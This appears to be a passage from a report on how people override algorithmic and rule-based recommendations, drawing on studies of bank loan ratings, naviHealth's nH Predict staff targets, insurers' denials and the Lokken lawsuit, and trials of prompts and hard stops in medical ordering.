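Small-business lending gives officers more room for judgement, since a company's accounts may show little about its owner's competence. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 ratings by 580 loan officers at six Swiss retail banks. The rating software combined a company's accounts and payment history with the officer's answers to seven questions about its management and outlook to produce a rating from 1 (worst) to 8 (best).

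The loan officer could override this rating in either direction but had to file a report with reasons, which could be as vague as "bank-specific reasons". Officers overrode 18% of all ratings. In 77% of cases, a credit officer then had to approve the rating and could change it. Loan officers knew in advance whether a rating would need approval, because this depended on their rank and on how much the bank had at stake. Brown and colleagues left out banks where an override itself triggered the approval, so their study shows how people respond when a colleague checks the whole rating.

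Officers did not put in less effort when a credit officer had the final say. They overrode ratings and gave answers other than "average" about as often as when no approval was required. But they proposed more favorable ratings when approval was required, by about 0.2 of a grade on average, equivalent to moving one client in five up a grade.

Credit officers seem to have expected inflated ratings. They lowered proposed ratings by 0.12 of a grade on average, about three fifths of the estimated inflation. They reversed about one in six overrides but hardly changed ratings that loan officers had improved through their answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers inflated ratings more through those answers, while less experienced ones relied more on open overrides. Loan officers therefore seem to have responded to the control of overrides by learning to inflate ratings in a less visible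 way, through their answers.

The corrections were also poorly targeted. Credit officers reversed upgrades from officers who seldom inflated ratings about as often as upgrades from officers who regularly did. An honest officer's client may therefore get a rating that is too low, because the credit officer assumes the proposed rating is exaggerated. This gives honest officers a reason to exaggerate too.

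Two of the banks had data on defaults, covering 3,889 ratings and 161 defaults. The loan officers' judgement helped predict which clients would default. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, raising the rating by one grade was associated with a default risk about 4 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 12.5%. The loan officers' judgement was about as informative when approval was required, despite the inflation. The credit officers' corrections did not help predict default, so when they reversed an upgrade, they were on average removing useful information.

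The evidence for inflation comes largely from comparing different banks, because three of them required approval for at least 90% of ratings and two for almost none. Within the one bank that had many ratings with required approval and many without, the estimate fell to 0.09 of a grade after allowing for officers' experience and was no longer statistically significant. The results on defaults are also based on few cases, so a small benefit from the corrections could have gone unnoticed.

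Berg's risk managers reduced defaults, while these credit officers did not improve the ratings, but the two results are compatible. A mortgage risk manager could refuse a loan after reading much the same documents as the loan officer, so she lost little information by never meeting the applicant. A credit officer who changed a small company's rating was often judging something that only the loan officer had seen. Berg also looks at which loans the bank made, whereas Brown and colleagues look at how well ratings predicted default, so the Swiss approval rule could still have prevented some bad loans that never entered the data.

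### Re-entering data until the score passes

One major European bank did not let loan officers override its software's decisions on consumer loans. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) uses data on 242,011 applications to the bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The software rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 and rejected everyone whose rating was worse than the cutoff. Officers could not add an opinion, but they could change the applicant's data and ask for a new rating.

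Officers had good reason to try. An officer's bonus could reach 25% of her salary and depended on the number and terms of the loans she made, with no deduction for defaults. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least weekly. It later checked a random sample of documents, but its official systems kept only the last rating. Officers generally did not know that one risk-management system stored every attempt.

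That system held 442,255 attempts, or 1.83 per application. In May 2009, for example, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The software gave it a rating of 12, one grade too poor to pass. She changed the income to €1,950 and the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. She then changed the debts to €19,000, which made it fail again, so she put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

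Some repeated attempts were surely honest corrections of typing errors. To separate these from manipulation, Berg and colleagues compared attempts before and after January 2009, when the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets the same. If officers were only fixing errors, the number of attempts should not have depended on the cutoff. The table shows the average number of attempts by first rating, and the one-year default rate for loans with a final rating exactly at the cutoff.

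| Period | Cutoff | Attempts, first rating at cutoff | Attempts, first rating one grade too poor | Defaults, one or two attempts | Defaults, more than two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| January 2009 – June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

When the cutoff changed, the jump in attempts moved with it. Applications with a first rating of 12 passed before the change and failed after it, and they averaged 0.83 more attempts after the change. At the cutoff, loans that had taken more than two attempts also defaulted more often. Officers had little need to make adjustments two grades better than the cutoff, and there the difference in default rates was only about half a percentage point in 2008 and had disappeared in the later period.

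Other details fit manipulation better than correction. Defaults were higher when the officer had spent less time on each attempt, and when she had lowered the figures for the applicant's debts or living costs. Those figures are easier to change than income or assets because she can leave an item out, whereas extra income needs a document. The first rating predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. If the new data had been more accurate, that improvement should have predicted default too.

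The bank's official override rate was zero throughout, so an auditor who looked only at the final ratings would have concluded that the bank always applied its cutoff. The bank's computers already held the evidence needed to catch the adjustments, but the risk managers had rarely used it. Checking every application that fails and then passes within minutes would be an easy first step. It might work less well once officers knew about it, since they could try out figures on paper or wait a day between attempts.

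In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) again conclude that officers with volume-based pay significantly manipulate ratings that use only hard data. This doesn't show that the bank should have allowed overrides, because they would probably have misused those too. But an override with a reason would at least have left the true debts on file.

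### Making it easier to disagree

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, did the reverse by making it easier for a random half of 428 lenders to depart from a model's recommendations. These lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They used a service called Credit2B, whose machine-learning model scored each customer and recommended a credit limit. Many had to attach the Credit2B report when they approved credit, and some needed a senior manager's agreement to depart from it.

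On 30 November 2018, half of the lenders got a slider on their screens, set to the recommended limit. They could move it up or down to reflect what they knew about the customer. This changed the limit in the report, so a lender could depart from the model and still have a report that matched the decision. The other lenders saw no change, and neither group knew about the experiment.

Some lenders had to follow the recommendation strictly, while others had at least limited room to depart from it. Across the whole sample, the credit lenders gave differed from the recommendation by 62% on average, although about a quarter of loans hardly differed from it. Once the slider appeared, this gap grew 18% more among the lenders who had it than among the others. The lenders with the slider made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved some credit towards customers with lower scores, without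 lending more in total.

Over the next two months, late payments by customers of the lenders with the slider fell by 13% more than in the other group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. The gains came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model probably had little data. When many suppliers were competing for a customer, lenders with the slider had worse payment results than the others. They may have accepted this risk to win business, since their total orders grew much more.

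The experiment gives some of the best evidence that friction can block useful overrides, but it changed more than the effort of disagreeing. Lenders with the slider also got an email, a webinar and a banner that encouraged them to use their private information. Sutherland, in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that the extra departures fell on newer clients, about whom a lender should usually know less. Sutherland's alternative explanation is salience, meaning that the slider may have drawn lenders' attention to these accounts. Costello and colleagues reply in part that lenders investigate new customers closely while the model has little history on them. They could not see how anyone moved the slider, and two months is too short to show whether the riskier customers eventually paid. (Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.)

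ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when asked to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. Such a prompt could help under any approval rule, and it costs much less than a second approver.

Whether a lender should make overrides easier depends on what its officers know and what it pays them for. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company whose loan officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions used more information that was hard to quantify, and less when their interests conflicted with the company's. A bank that pays bonuses for loan volume might therefore benefit more from changing those bonuses than from requiring a second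 approval.

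## Staff targets tied to an algorithm in US nursing-home coverage

The US company naviHealth manages nursing-home care for health insurers. It measured its case managers by how closely patients' stays matched an algorithm's prediction, a goal that reinforced the insurers' financial interest. By contrast, the bank in Berg's mortgage study paid loan officers for volume but used risk managers to restrain them.

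Most of the evidence comes from Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, who obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. The documents are strong evidence that this adherence target existed, but the evidence on how managers enforced it is weaker because it comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. UnitedHealth Group, which owns naviHealth, disputes their account.

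### Who pays for recovery after hospital

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Under traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and nursing homes directly. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer must cover at least the same basic care. By 2023, most people eligible for Medicare were in a Medicare Advantage plan, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

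*Post-acute care* is the care a patient needs after leaving the hospital, such as help learning to walk again after a broken hip. In 2022 traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 on an average nursing-home stay and about $1,907 on 30 days of home visits. An insurer paid a fixed amount per member therefore gains when patients go home sooner. Nursing homes have had the opposite incentive, and for decades some kept patients longer than necessary, so their objections to a discharge date aren't neutral evidence either.

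NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of six million earlier patients. It estimates how much therapy the patient will need, how long the stay will last and when it should end. But some earlier patients went home because they ran out of money or had relatives to look after them, so the length of their stays is an imperfect guide to how much care they needed. NaviHealth has published no study of the algorithm's accuracy, so, as with Poland's profiling tool, there is no error rate to compare with how often staff disagreed with the algorithm.

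### From a predicted date to an appeal

When a patient arrives at a nursing home, a case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the medical details and gets a predicted length of stay. The case manager collects the records and decides whether to press for more time or recommend that payment stop. One of naviHealth's physicians makes the final decision. A patient who disagrees can appeal to an outside contractor that reviews cases for Medicare.

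| Stage | Who decides | How an extension can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Case manager | She doesn't ask for one, or her manager talks her out of it |
| Review | NaviHealth physician | The physician refuses and issues a denial |
| Appeal | Medicare's contractor | The patient doesn't appeal, or loses |
| After a successful appeal | Case manager and physician | A new review leads to another denial |

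naviHealth told case managers to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the predicted date. Former staff compared the process to an assembly line that they had to stop to get anyone more care. The predicted date was not strictly a default, though, because payment stopped only after a physician had issued a denial.

Some employees doubted that the physicians examined the cases. In 2021, employees complained that a physician kept rejecting their recommendations, including for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that naviHealth was unaware of these complaints and trained its physicians to read every document.

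Patients who win an appeal might face another denial within days. Gloria Bent told STAT that she overturned two denials for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but lost her appeal of a third, which arrived days after her second win. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day. A naviHealth spokesperson said repeat denials can occur because an obstacle to going home has been removed, for instance by installing a ramp, or because the company disagrees with the contractor that decided the appeal.

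### One extra week under a 1% target

In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company measured the difference across a case manager's patients as a group. In Ross and Herman's example, if the algorithm projects a total of 100 days for 10 patients, they may stay at most 101 days between them. The 2022 target would have allowed 103.

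Suppose each of the ten patients has a predicted stay of 10 days, and one develops an infection and needs an extra week. The total rises from 100 to 107 days, which exceeds both targets. To bring it back to 101, the other nine would have to leave a combined six days early.

A case manager with more patients has slightly more room to extend a stay beyond the algorithm's prediction. One had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease. The algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for him. If that prediction were typical, the case manager could give one patient in 14 an extra week under the 3% target, and one in 41 under the 1% target.

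Early departures leave room to extend other patients' stays, because the 2023 document counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital. If one of the ten patients got worse and returned to hospital after three days, the case manager's figures could improve, and the seven unused days would offset another patient's extra week.

Case managers can also miss their targets by chance. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, but the time patients need varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of eight days, so that about two thirds of them fall within eight days of it. If a case manager has 100 patients with predicted stays of 17 days, and every one of them leaves on exactly the right day, she would still miss the 1% target about 42% of the time and the 3% target about 26% of the time.

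The target resembles Frankel's rule on average test scores because it lets staff choose which patients get exceptions. But former employees said missing the target could lead to discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules supported the extra days. If so, the target worked like the flat penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which can deter someone from overriding a recommendation they are certain is wrong.

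### Questions, audits and a dismissal

Case managers also had to log their conversations with patients and nursing homes, and managers audited the logs. A training document told case managers to discuss the predicted date on the first visit and again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. If a nurse objected that it was unsafe for a patient to leave, the case manager could answer that the prediction was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

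Asking why a patient needs a longer stay is reasonable, since the reason may not be in the algorithm's data. A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was supposed to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But managers seem to have asked for explanations mainly when patients stayed too long. Former employees said managers wanted to know why a patient had missed the discharge date, and questioned whether staff who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining. Having to explain may have improved some requests, a possibility that experiments on accountability have tested. But naviHealth staff also had a target to meet, which discouraged requests whether or not they were justified.

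Managers also tracked appeals for each case manager. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked for naviHealth, had the impression that managers wanted her to do more to persuade patients, although the tracking could in principle have made staff more careful about recommending denials. Managers told staff to ask patients why they had appealed, which one former case manager called "almost like a threat". The company said it was trying to find unresolved problems, not to intimidate anyone.

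NaviHealth put Lynch on a performance plan and then dismissed her in the spring of 2023. She said the reasons were missed performance goals, including the target for length of stay, and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her account suggests that the target could affect someone's job, but not that missing it was enough to get her dismissed.

Separate rules restricted who could enter a nursing home. Frontline staff could approve many requests themselves, but only a physician could deny one. Until November 2023, staff had to send requests from certain groups to a physician, including those from most permanent nursing-home residents who wanted skilled care after a hospital stay. A current and a former employee said the physicians usually denied these requests. NaviHealth said the cases were complex and that it did not know the denial rate. The current employee said that after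 NaviHealth relaxed the rules, managers asked staff to list approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. The company's spokesperson was unaware of this instruction.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth disputes that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. The company says medical directors make all adverse coverage decisions and base them on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or "a performance goal tied to any single quality metric". It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps families and care providers plan for what a patient may need in the nursing home and afterwards.

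The company also says it considers many factors when it assesses clinicians and focuses on the overall quality of their work. The naviHealth spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it. The spokesperson said they would not apply the target to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone.

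Most of this could be true even if the former employees are right. A physician may apply Medicare's criteria to every file while the target affects which extensions case managers argue for. The target also did not prevent every long stay, since the staff in one internal presentation met it early in 2023 but went over it by the summer.

Neither side has published how many extensions case managers requested or how many the physicians granted, so outsiders cannot calculate an override rate. UnitedHealth's records could show whether the target affected case managers' recommendations. It probably did if those close to the limit requested fewer extensions than colleagues further from it, for patients in similar condition.

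### What the Senate investigators added

The Senate report draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS. Its figures cover requests to enter a nursing home or similar facility, so they don't measure how often insurers ended stays early. The table shows the share of requests for skilled nursing facilities that each insurer initially denied.

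| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for it. However, the rate had already tripled by 2020, before naviHealth took over. Humana had a contract with naviHealth throughout the period, but its denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019, so using naviHealth did not by itself lead to more denials.

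The investigators also found an internal presentation from January 2022 in which a naviHealth care coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told them that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided on admissions. The company also tested a different tool, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review, and found that denials increased. In its minutes, it attributed the increase to evidence that the first review had missed. That may be right, but a tool that helps reviewers find reasons to deny requests will increase denials even if reviewers miss just as many reasons to approve them.

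The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites STAT on the staff targets and presents no documents of its own about them. It concludes, more cautiously than STAT, that insurers "may be pressuring human reviewers" to follow predictive tools.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth on behalf of everyone in a similar position. They allege that it used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors and made employees follow it under threat of dismissal.

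Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents state that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on care. The case may therefore depend on whether those people made the decisions themselves or simply approved the algorithm's.

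The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins, and pays the few claims that get near the end of the appeals process so that none reaches a court. He had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so his ruling does not establish them.

According to the ruling, UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. It probably meant that it didn't use the tool for coverage decisions, since UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Response to Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) includes a section on how care coordinators use it. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).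 In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents in six of seven disputed categories, wholly or in part, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

That order did not decide which side was right. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

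### Appeals and the algorithm's error rate

The plaintiffs also allege that patients win over 90% of their appeals. Many people have repeated this as a "90% error rate" for nH Predict, but it covers only the denials that patients chose to appeal. If patients appealed 100 of 1,000 denials and won 90, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99%, if every one was wrong.

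Potter explains that the 90% figure covers only challenged denials, and adds that about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 0.2% figure can't be right for nursing-home care across the industry. Medicare Advantage patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation services in 2022. If only 0.2% of these decisions were appealed, insurers would have ended services about 114 million times in a programme with about 31 million members.

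A random sample of denials is a better guide. Federal inspectors examined one from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to the Senate report. In 2023, patients appealed about 12% of denied requests and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers or reviewers overturned roughly 10% of all denials. Both figures cover all care that needs advance approval, and neither separates out denials involving nH Predict.

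The algorithm predicts the length of a stay, but physicians issue the denials, so even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure the algorithm's accuracy. A patient might win an appeal because her condition changed after the prediction, or because the nursing home sent better records. Measuring the algorithm's error would require comparing predicted stays with the time patients needed, as judged by clinicians who had not seen the prediction.

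### Denials in about a second at Cigna

Another large insurer, Cigna, faces a lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which checks whether a treatment matches an approved diagnosis. According to Potter, the complaint alleges that Cigna's doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in 2023 that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

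Cigna's doctors didn't need a target to keep agreeing with its system, because agreeing was so much quicker than reviewing a claim properly. If reading a patient's file takes five minutes, a doctor could sign 250 denials in that time, at 1.2 seconds each. The pressure on naviHealth staff came instead from what might happen to them if they departed from the algorithm's prediction.

Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that the review happens after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. Checking a code may take only a second, but deciding whether a particular patient needed the treatment takes longer. Patients who have already been treated could still face a bill.

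### Rules on individual review

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances. They may not rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

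Some states have similar rules. A California law in force since January 2025 requires insurers' AI tools to use the individual's medical history and circumstances, and allows only licensed professionals to deny coverage on medical grounds. But federal law overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, except rules on licensing and solvency, so the California law probably does not protect patients like Lokken.

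Neither the federal rules nor the California law limits staff targets. Both regulate how an insurer decides about an individual patient, while naviHealth's target applied to the total for a group. Even if a physician reassessed every patient individually, as CMS requires, the case managers who prepared the files could still have a 1% target to meet.

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that CMS require insurers' internal review committees to write rules to stop predictive tools from influencing staff decisions. Such rules could ban adherence targets, though the recommendation doesn't mention them. In 2026 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS for updated records (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*). In the published letter, addressed to Humana,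 they ask what the company has done to protect clinicians from undue influence by such tools. They also ask how many patients who won an appeal then received another notice ending their coverage, and how soon.

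## Written reasons, hard stops and defaults in medical ordering

Outsiders can't tell how much naviHealth's target changed its case managers' recommendations. There is much better evidence on how software affects doctors' orders for drugs, tests and referrals. Hospital software can require a reason from the doctor, block an order or fill in a preferred option, and researchers have tested all three in randomised trials.

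Most of these trials involve fixed rules or clinical guidelines, not models that learn from data. For example, an alert may appear because two drugs are on a list of dangerous combinations. The results are a fair guide to how people respond to friction, because typing a sentence or phoning a pharmacist takes as long when the recommendation comes from a learned model. They are less useful for judging whether friction prevents the right overrides. A doctor usually knows why a guideline exists and when it doesn't apply, but she may have no idea why a model flagged her patient. Researchers can also often treat the guideline as the right answer, whereas nobody may know how often a new model is wrong.

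### A typed reason for each antibiotic

Antibiotics don't help against colds, flu or most cases of bronchitis, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways to discourage this at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They educated all 248 clinicians on the guidelines, then randomly assigned each practice to use none, some or all of the measures for 18 months.

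Under *accountable justification*, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections was prompted to type a reason. The prompt warned that the reason would be visible in the patient's record, and that "no justification given" would appear there if she left the box empty. If she cancelled the antibiotic, neither would appear. *Suggested alternatives* showed other treatments on the screen. *Peer comparison* was a regular email that told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers", those who prescribed the fewest unneeded antibiotics.

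The percentages below are the share of visits for infections that antibiotics don't help in which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic. Those prescriptions went against the guideline, so the percentages are override rates.

| Practices | Start of trial | Month 18 | Fall beyond that in control practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
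| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The control practices improved by 11 points without any of the three measures. The education may have helped, and the clinicians may have changed their behavior because they knew researchers were watching. In a before-and-after comparison, the typed reason would have appeared to produce an improvement of 18 points instead of 7, which is a good reason to distrust such comparisons elsewhere.

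Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports that the two successful measures prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. That figure fits practices that used both measures, since the separate reductions of 7.0 and 5.2 percentage points add up to about one in eight. The typed reason alone would prevent about one for every fourteen patients.

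A doctor could in principle have recorded bronchitis as pneumonia, for which antibiotics are appropriate, and the visit would have dropped out of the count. But most of the prescriptions that the prompt deterred were probably mistakes, because the guidelines rarely support antibiotics in these cases. Requiring a typed reason therefore seems to have prevented mainly bad overrides.

### After the prompt disappeared

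The researchers then ended the measures and followed the practices for another year. Unneeded prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had typed reasons, and from 4.8% to 6.3% among those who had received the emails, Medical Xpress (2017) reports. In control practices it fell from 14% to 12%. The starting figures differ slightly from the trial's final ones. The gap between the justification group and the controls shrank from about 8 points to 2. Only the email group still did significantly better than the controls, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

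The researchers suggest that the emails made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves, while the effect of the typed reason depended on the prompt being there. Clinicians mostly did not keep prescribing less after the prompt disappeared, which is some evidence that writing reasons had not taught them that their reasons were weak. They may have found the note embarrassing or tiresome to write and so avoided overriding, or the prompt may have made them think again each time, with nothing carrying over to the next patient. The follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way an organisation that wants the effect has to keep the prompt. Jeffrey Linder, who led the follow-up, said it might make sense for clinics to keep the measures permanently.

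A later review of trials on antibiotics for children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026), similarly found that measures involving accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone.

### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

Doctors give reasons far more often for overriding drug-safety alerts, which appear when an order conflicts with a recorded allergy, another drug or a standard dose. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites a review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

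The recorded reasons are often worthless. Staff at two Saudi hospitals overrode about 4.2 million alerts, each time with a menu of eleven reasons to choose from. They chose none in 37.7% of cases, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. In another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records only that a doctor wanted the override. They typed something in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the legible entries, such as "allowed by doctor", suggest that the person typing was carrying out someone else's decision and may not have known the reason.

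Even a sensible-looking reason can be false. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by 62 primary care clinicians who overrode them especially often. The most common reason, in 43.9% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". The researchers checked patients' charts for 121 of these overrides, all of which they considered medically appropriate, and found that the clinician had done the monitoring in only 43 (36%). Clinicians also chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times.

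*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, also lists "will monitor" among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction alerts. The answer is convenient because it lets clinicians acknowledge that the alert had some merit and sound responsible while leaving the order unchanged.

An override with a stock reason can still be appropriate. Slight and colleagues judged about two thirds of the overrides appropriate, even though they had picked clinicians with high override rates. The other third included combinations that put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart. The recorded reasons would have been little help in telling the two groups apart.

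The override rate for allergy alerts is even higher. In the 2023 data from *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right. More than half of the alerts concerned opioids, and the most frequently recorded reactions included itching and nausea, which are common side effects of opioids and seldom signs of a true allergy. But clinicians also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions. Those allergy records may have been mostly wrong as well, or clinicians may have stopped reading the alerts.

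Reasons seem more informative when the recommendation raises a real clinical question. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes an alert that recommended blood-pressure drugs for people with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, and the reasons they gave most often were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are plausible reasons to wait, although the study of drug interactions shows that people may select a plan from a menu and never carry it out.

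Making doctors respond to an alert may not change what they order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with alerts about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with painkillers such as ibuprofen, which increase the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Some clinicians had to respond to the alert, while others got a standard one that they could ignore. Clinicians dropped the order after about 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the standard ones, so requiring a response had no measurable benefit.

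### A near-complete block in Philadelphia

The University of Pennsylvania researchers also tested a much stronger measure, a hard stop on prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. It began in August 2006 and covered nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all junior doctors, at two hospitals.

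Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, and they continued to do so for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. For the other half, the software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". These clinicians could still get the antibiotic by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the patient needed it to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

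Clinicians used this second route for only seven of the 194 alerts, even though a single false entry would have saved them a phone call. They may have been honest, or they may not have known about the route, because the message mentioned only the pharmacy.

With the hard stop, clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 43% of alerts, compared with 86.5% of the 148 occasions when an alert would have appeared in the other group. The study's summary describes clinicians with the hard stop as 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure refers to odds; the probability of reordering fell by about half. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

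The university's ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to leave half of the clinicians without it. It later had the trial stopped early because the block had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two patients who needed warfarin had to wait, one for a day and the other for three. In the records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

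Four patients are a small number, but only 52 patients had orders that triggered the hard stop, so the block disrupted treatment for about one in 13 of them. Whether that was too many depends on how much bleeding it prevented, which the researchers did not measure. Suppose that it spared 23 of the 52 patients the combination, in line with the 44-point difference between the groups, and that the combination causes a serious bleed in 5% of patients. The block would then have prevented about one bleed at the price of four delays. At a 30% risk it would have prevented seven. (Both risks are invented, and the 44 points refer to alerts, not patients.)

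The main measure of success also missed the problem. It counted a doctor who didn't reorder the antibiotic within ten minutes as having made the desired response, even if her patient needed it and she had given up. An organisation that judges a hard stop only by how many overrides it prevents will therefore count some harm as success. The ethics board learned of the delays because it had insisted on monthly monitoring.

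### Evidence from other hard stops

Hospitals have used hard stops for many other purposes. Powers and colleagues at Yale reviewed 32 articles about them, defining a hard stop as any alert that either prevents an action or allows it only if a third party overrides the block. A soft stop lets the user proceed after giving a reason. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that 11 of the 15 studies on how care was delivered found an improvement, as did half of the studies on patients' health. The benefits included fewer blood clots in injured patients and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

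Four of the studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Three found that hard stops worked better, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the four compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, so they provide little evidence about whether hard stops are safer, and safety was the concern that ended the Philadelphia trial.

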